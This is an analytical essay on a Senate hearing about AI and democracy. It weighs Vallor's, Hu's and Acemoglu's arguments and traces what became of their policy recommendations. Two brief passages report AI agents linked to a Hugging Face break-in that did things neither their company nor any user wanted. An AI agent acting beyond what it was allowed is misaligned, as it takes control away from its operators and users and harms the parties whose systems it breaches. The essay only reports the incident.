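Vallor cites older writers to support her claim that AI erodes people's confidence in themselves. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1954 against passing responsibility to a machine, "whether it can learn or not", because the responsibility would come back "seated on the whirlwind". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed in 1976 that people had begun to rely on autonomous machines just as they stopped trusting their own autonomy. The philosopher Hans Jonas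 wrote in 1984 that "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least".

These quotations show that the worry is old, but not that AI is now making it come true. In the surveys Vallor cites, young people are losing faith in democracy, but they blame politicians, and she says plainly that AI isn't the cause. She offers no evidence that hearing about superhuman AI makes anyone trust voters or legislatures less. Wiener doesn't entirely support her view. In 1960 he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, which is close to Russell's point about King Midas.

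There is better evidence that some people in the industry would hand over important decisions. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Axios stood by its report.

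In 2023 Vallor's main example of the attitude she feared was Altman, who had called humans the "biological bootloader" for a higher intelligence. Three years later he was defending human control. Leaders may say this for show, but they evidently think the public would dislike the alternative. That suggests people haven't lost as much confidence in themselves as she feared.

Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The uses of AI that concern Vallor most fall between the two. She mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which forced the government to resign in 2021 after an automated system harmed thousands of innocent families. Deciding whether a claim looks suspicious is a task, but it becomes closer to governing when a system does it for every claimant in a country.

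### AI as a rival to the Constitution

Hu told the senators that AI is "more of a philosophy than a technology". She argued that a system that sorts people and predicts what they will do has a built-in view of what counts as knowledge and which differences between people matter. Once agencies and companies act on its results, that view starts to govern people who never voted for it. The Constitution is also a philosophy of government, one that divides power and guarantees rights, so AI can conflict with it. Hu compares the two by dividing each into three "opaque boxes", stages whose workings and assumptions are hidden from the people they affect.

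| Stage | In AI | In constitutional law |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Data and algorithms that the people affected can't see or can't follow | A text that gives little of its philosophy outside the Preamble, so that readers turn to sources such as the Federalist Papers |
| Translation | The assumptions of those who build, sell and use the system, who may not notice them | Judges' interpretations, which vary with the method they use |
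| Application | Effects on society that people may not be aware of | The way the law distributes power and rights in practice, under the influence of history and social movements |

The table is fairer to AI than most complaints about black boxes because it shows that constitutional law can be obscure too. Hu adds that lawyers and judges have sometimes brought old biases into it. But courts publish reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and the people can amend the text, whereas someone who loses a job or a benefit because of an AI score may never learn that the score existed. This difference is the strongest part of Hu's case, though the table's symmetrical layout somewhat obscures it.

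Hu also builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's description of free speech as a triangle of governments, technology companies and speakers. She adds AI systems as a fourth corner and extends the figure to constitutional rights in general. Rights were once a matter between citizens and their government, she told Peters, but all four parties now negotiate them, and she questioned whether this is compatible with constitutional democracy.

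It isn't obvious that AI should be a separate party to the social contract. In 2023 an AI system was a company's product, and treating it as a separate party could give the company an excuse. In a chapter written that year, which Ganesh summarizes in *Publications*, Vallor and Ganesh said that current AI lacked the kind of agency that can bear responsibility. They wanted people to create new forms of responsibility for what AI makes possible, as people had done for steamboats. The Hugging Face agents give Hu's version some support, since they did things that neither the company nor any user wanted. Lawyers have begun to consider the legal implications. The research institute LawAI has a programme on "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to obey the law themselves, though a system can need legal limits without being a party to the social contract.

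The rules that companies write for their models are a good test of Hu's thesis. She noted that one company already called its rules a constitution. That company was Anthropic, which had asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organized the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models are to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

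Hu was right that such systems carry a philosophy, since companies now write it down. Publishing it makes AI less opaque than she feared, at least in the stage she calls translation, because anyone can read the values and object to them. But readers still can't tell from the document whether training has made a model follow it. It also lacks most of what makes a constitution worth having. Users can't vote on it or appeal to an independent court, and the company can rewrite it. When OpenAI lists human agency as a value, it decides for its users what respecting their self-governance requires. Anthropic's experiment gave the public a say, but only because the company chose to ask. These documents don't displace the U.S. Constitution, which still binds any government agency that uses a model. The rivalry is more serious on questions the law doesn't address, or where officials follow a model's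 answer without checking it.

Most of the harms that worried Hu already have legal names. When a benefits agency scores families for fraud, a family can bring a due process claim if it couldn't see or contest its score, or a discrimination claim if the system treated some groups worse than others. Hu's thesis adds the question of who decided what counts as suspicious, and whether they had the authority to govern. A system could give every family a hearing and treat all groups alike even if no one with that authority had made the decision. The question is worth asking, although lawyers already ask something similar when a legislature hands its powers to an agency. But it doesn't apply to all AI, since a program that forecasts the weather, for example, doesn't govern anyone. Hu would have done better to limit her thesis, as Vallor did, to systems that affect people's liberties and opportunities.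 When Peters asked her for one concrete action, she proposed updating the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which a lawyer could support without believing that AI is a philosophy.

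## What humanists add to AI policy, and what became of the recommendations

Hu's proposal to update the Civil Rights Act doesn't depend on her philosophy, which raises the question of what Congress gained from hearing the philosophy. Vallor came closest to an answer near the end of the session, when Jacky Rosen asked how lawmakers should weigh an AI system's accuracy against its efficiency. Vallor said it depends entirely on the setting. She said accuracy matters far more in irreversible life-and-death decisions, but efficiency may matter more when the system only helps a low-stakes process waste less.

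She also said that technologists understand their systems but have a "very, very limited view of the context" in which people will use them. Many social scientists, humanities researchers and legal scholars know those settings well, but haven't had the chance, or haven't taken the time, to learn what the systems can do. She wanted Congress to invest in people who know both.

Philosophers are more useful when the stakes of a decision are easy to misjudge than when lives are at stake and the need for accuracy is obvious. For example, an engineer might reasonably consider a mistaken finding of benefits fraud low stakes because the agency can reverse it. But Vallor lists bankruptcies and the separation of children from innocent families among the harms that automated decisions have already caused, and a successful appeal doesn't undo those.

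Acemoglu gave Josh Hawley a similar example about hiring. Graduates do better in the labor market overall, so a hiring system might learn to prefer them even for semi-manual work. The more employers relied on it, the more people would come to believe that an electrician needs a degree. Someone who knew the trade would spot this mistake, which a check against past hiring alone might miss.

### What the witnesses brought

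Philosophers can question the terms of a debate. When Peters asked what was missing from the discussion, Vallor said lawmakers should see AI systems as governable, not as natural forces. People built these systems for particular purposes, under incentives that Congress can change.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) offers some evidence that senators needed to hear this. Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found throughout it the idea that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Senators also dropped the companies' caveats. OpenAI's Sam Altman told them that current systems couldn't yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

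Leach thinks senators took such ideas from the industry, but her evidence is mixed. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI genie is out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker didn't get it from him. Blumenthal thought a pause unlikely but still wanted to regulate, and he told the November panel that his own framework included licences and testing before release.

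Humanists can also contribute historical cases, though at this hearing the economist did this as much as the philosopher. Rosen asked how international standards could protect American values when countries such as China don't share them. Acemoglu said the United States couldn't control China but could agree on standards with its allies and set an example. He compared this to renewable energy, which he said became attractive in China and India after Western countries led the investment in it. The comparison is weaker for surveillance, because a country can want cheap solar power whatever its politics, but a government that wants to watch its citizens won't stop because another country has built something useful with AI, such as a good tutoring program. Acemoglu had told Maggie Hassan that Huawei alone had exported surveillance technology to more than 60 countries.

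Witnesses like these can also say which values a rule should protect. When Laphonza Butler raised wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, Hu answered that the Constitution commits the country to fairness in criminal justice, and that courts might need to adopt a broader reading of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. More accurate software would then be only part of the solution, because even if a system identified everyone at a protest correctly and caused no mistaken arrests, people might still be afraid to attend.

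The panel had only one humanist, so the hearing is a poor test of what the humanities add that law and economics can't. It better supports inviting people who study institutions and values, whatever their department.

### What they asked Congress to do

| Witness | Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A federal research agency modeled on the National Institutes of Health | Fund AI that helps people work, in areas such as teaching, health care and skilled trades |
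| Acemoglu | Equal taxation of labor and equipment | Remove a tax incentive to automate |
| Acemoglu | Taxes on digital advertising | Discourage manipulation and make room for services funded by subscriptions or donations |
| Acemoglu | Rights over data | Create a market in which companies pay for good data |
| Vallor | Rights impact assessments before a system goes into use | Find likely harms early, with help from the people affected |
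| Vallor | Independent audits of high-risk systems | Catch problems that appear only in use |
| Vallor | Stronger liability and redress | Make developers bear the cost of avoidable harm |
| Hu | An amended Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Cover discrimination by automated systems |
| Hu | A constitutional amendment on privacy | Make privacy a fundamental right and let Congress legislate to protect it |

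Acemoglu also suggested limits on workplace surveillance and tougher antitrust enforcement. Vallor developed her three recommendations with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Hu made both of hers in answers to senators, and neither appears in her written testimony.

Nothing links the measures described below to the hearing, and several were under way before it.

### Rules for the government's own AI

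Of the recommendations, Vallor's call for impact assessments has fared best. A week before she testified, the White House Office of Management and Budget published draft rules requiring federal agencies to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety. It finalized the rules in March 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, but the budget office's replacement rules, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, still require agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and offer people a way to appeal.

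This is less than Vallor wanted. The duty falls on the agency, not the developer, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive it. A later president can also replace the memorandum without Congress's approval.

In July 2023 the committee approved Peters's bill to give each agency a chief AI officer, but Congress never passed it. Biden's order created the posts anyway, and Trump's rules kept them. In 2024 Peters and the Republican Thom Tillis introduced a broader bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies assess the risks of AI before buying or using it. The committee approved that bill too, but it expired when the Congress ended in January 2025. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Rand Paul replaced Peters as chairman.

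European Union legislation went further. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. The Act lets most developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, which falls short of the independent audits Vallor proposed. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to do impact assessments, then postponed it before it took effect. New York City has required outside audits for bias in automated hiring tools since July 2023, four months before the hearing.

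### Liability, civil rights and privacy

Vallor explained her liability proposal to Butler by comparing it to the "polluter pays" principle in environmental law. A company that must pay for cleaning up has a reason to run a cleaner factory. When Peters asked for a single action, she added that Congress might cap the liability of companies that invest in safety, so that smaller, careful firms aren't scared off. Pollution is easier to deal with, though, because inspectors can measure what comes out of a pipe. Someone who loses a job because of a biased score first has to find out that the score existed, so liability would work well only with the audits.

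Europe has a partial version in its revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies from 9 December 2026. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability. In the United States, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to let people sue the developers of defective AI systems. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far existing law applies.

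The bill closest to Hu's proposed amendment to the 1964 Civil Rights Act is Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, though it would be a separate law. But in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally harms one group more than others. Discrimination by software is often of this kind, so Hu's amendment would matter more now than when she proposed it, but would also be harder to pass.

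Hu's privacy amendment was always unlikely to be adopted. Adkins reported that Hu raised it as a possibility when Ossoff asked what could give privacy law a firmer foundation. Ossoff found the idea intriguing but pointed out how hard it is to amend the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The country last ratified an amendment in 1992.

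### Acemoglu's economic proposals

Acemoglu's tax proposal was among the most precise at the hearing. He estimated that employers and workers together pay 25–30% in tax on labor, while investment in equipment and computers is taxed at only about 5%. He offered several ways to narrow the gap, including lower payroll taxes, smaller deductions for capital and higher corporate taxes. Congress did the reverse in the tax law of July 2025, which permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

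No federal agency has taken on Acemoglu's pro-worker research agenda. The closest program is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that the National Science Foundation began in January 2024 to give researchers computing power and data, but it doesn't favor research that helps workers. Leach cites an earlier criticism that the plan for such a resource would spend public money on the large models the industry already wanted while calling this "democratizing" AI. Acemoglu raised a similar concern, telling Peters that leading university AI researchers depend on company money, so a new agency would need an explicit aim of funding research that companies neglect.

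Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022, but there is no federal tax. On data, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. Acemoglu had instead favored collective ownership of data, for example by groups of writers or artists. He told Ossoff that individual ownership wouldn't work well, because anyone can help a computer recognize cats, so people would undercut one another until the data was worth almost nothing.

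### Does testimony change legislation?

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up 25% of the witnesses classified, and people from universities and think tanks together made up 8%. Committees called more researchers when they were exploring a subject, and more unions and trade associations once they had a specific bill to promote. The November panel fits this pattern, since it had three professors and no bill to promote.

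In the later book *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You measured how much of each testimony consisted of "analytical information", meaning statements about a policy that evidence could show to be false. Officials and researchers scored highest, and testimony became less analytical as committees grew more polarized. The measure helps distinguish evidence from anecdote, but it would undervalue much of what a philosopher says. No data could refute Vallor's claim that free people shouldn't live under powers they can't hold to account, because it is an argument about a policy's purpose.

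It is harder to tell whether any of this changes laws. Blumenthal said in September 2023 that he could tie his AI framework to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". He was thanking witnesses, so he had reason to be generous, but the claim is unusually specific. Altman ran OpenAI, the best-known company that the framework would regulate.

In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) say that researchers have lacked a large-scale way to trace how committee discussions influence bills. Their method compares versions of a bill from before and after a hearing, using AI to look for plausible ways that what people said led to the changes. It couldn't determine the influence of the November hearing, which had no bill to compare.

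Congress may also need experts of its own to make good use of outside ones. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science and new technology until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared committees that had relied heavily on information produced within Congress with those that hadn't, before and after the change. The committees that had relied on it most then invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, rather than more to make up for the loss, perhaps because nobody was left who knew whom to ask.

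### Three complaints about expert panels

Senators may choose professors who already agree with them. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) compared the arguments of members and witnesses. It found that members tended to choose witnesses who argued as they did in hearings on abortion, but it found no such pattern in hearings on genetically modified food. AI in 2023 was probably closer to genetically modified food, since neither party had a settled position on it. Even so, the November panel agreed on most things.

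A change of majority can produce a panel that leans the other way. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes the line-up for a House hearing in May 2025. Witnesses from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and R Street, a free-market think tank, would warn against regulation, while a witness for the Democrats defended state laws. An R Street analyst testified at three House hearings on AI within three months. Vallor and that analyst would have had a more useful debate with each other than either had on a friendly panel.

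Another complaint, which is partly fair, is that philosophical advice is too vague to turn into law. Vallor didn't say what a victim would have to prove, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the agency using its system. Hu gave her Civil Rights Act proposal only a few sentences. But Congress employs lawyers to draft bills, and later events suggest that vagueness wasn't the main obstacle. Legislators could easily have understood Acemoglu's tax figures, but they wanted something else.

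The most serious complaint is that these witnesses don't know enough about the technology. Acemoglu told Blumenthal that AI's factual errors were "very easy to deal with". Vallor called AI systems "pattern amplifiers" without the capacity for good judgment, and Leach goes further, writing that models copy instead of learning. Leach's claim is hard to reconcile with systems that solve new problems at the mathematical olympiad, and a law based on it would prepare the country for the wrong dangers.

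Vallor had conceded the general point to Rosen, and technical witnesses have the opposite weakness. Stuart Russell told senators in July that he had estimated the cash value of general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach objects that Russell didn't explain the evidence for this estimate at the hearing. An economist testifying beside him could have asked him for that evidence.

### Other ways into policy

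A scholar at a hearing gets five minutes and a few questions. Vallor's publicly funded BRAID programme (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) brings the arts and humanities into work on AI and tries to build longer relationships with government, companies and charities. In April 2023 her student Bhargavi Ganesh presented her early research on steamboats to staff from two British government bodies, the Office for AI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Vallor describes the presentation as a source of lessons for officials and doesn't claim that it changed a policy. It reached people whose job was to work out the details, which a Senate hearing often doesn't.

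Acemoglu could also reach senators through the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organized in the autumn of 2023. He attended the one on the workforce. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation, but left most of the lawmaking to committees. More funding was the easy part of what Acemoglu wanted, since his argument was about how the money should be spent.

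The best evidence that contact with researchers affects legislators comes from a randomized trial outside AI. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked congressional offices what they were already working on, then matched them with researchers who studied it. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* explains that the trial randomly assigned 96 offices to get this help or go without it. Offices that got help didn't introduce more bills on children and families, the subject of the trial, but they introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, according to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*. This is a modest success, because a bill can cite research and still be bad or fail to pass. But it suggests that a humanist who wants to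 help should start with a problem an office is already working on.

Fellowships can provide this sort of contact for longer. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places people in Washington to work on AI and other emerging technologies, and doesn't limit its fellowships to engineers.

Philosophers have had a more direct effect inside AI companies than any witness at the November hearing has had on federal law. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models and was the main author of the constitution Anthropic published for them in January 2026. The company uses the document in training, so her ideas about honesty and good judgment help shape how a widely used system behaves.

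Her employer can also overrule her, and such jobs may not last. Vallor notes that several AI companies cut or closed their ethics and safety teams in 2022 and 2023, just as they were releasing new generative tools. A few years earlier, Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-led its ethical AI team, after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models.
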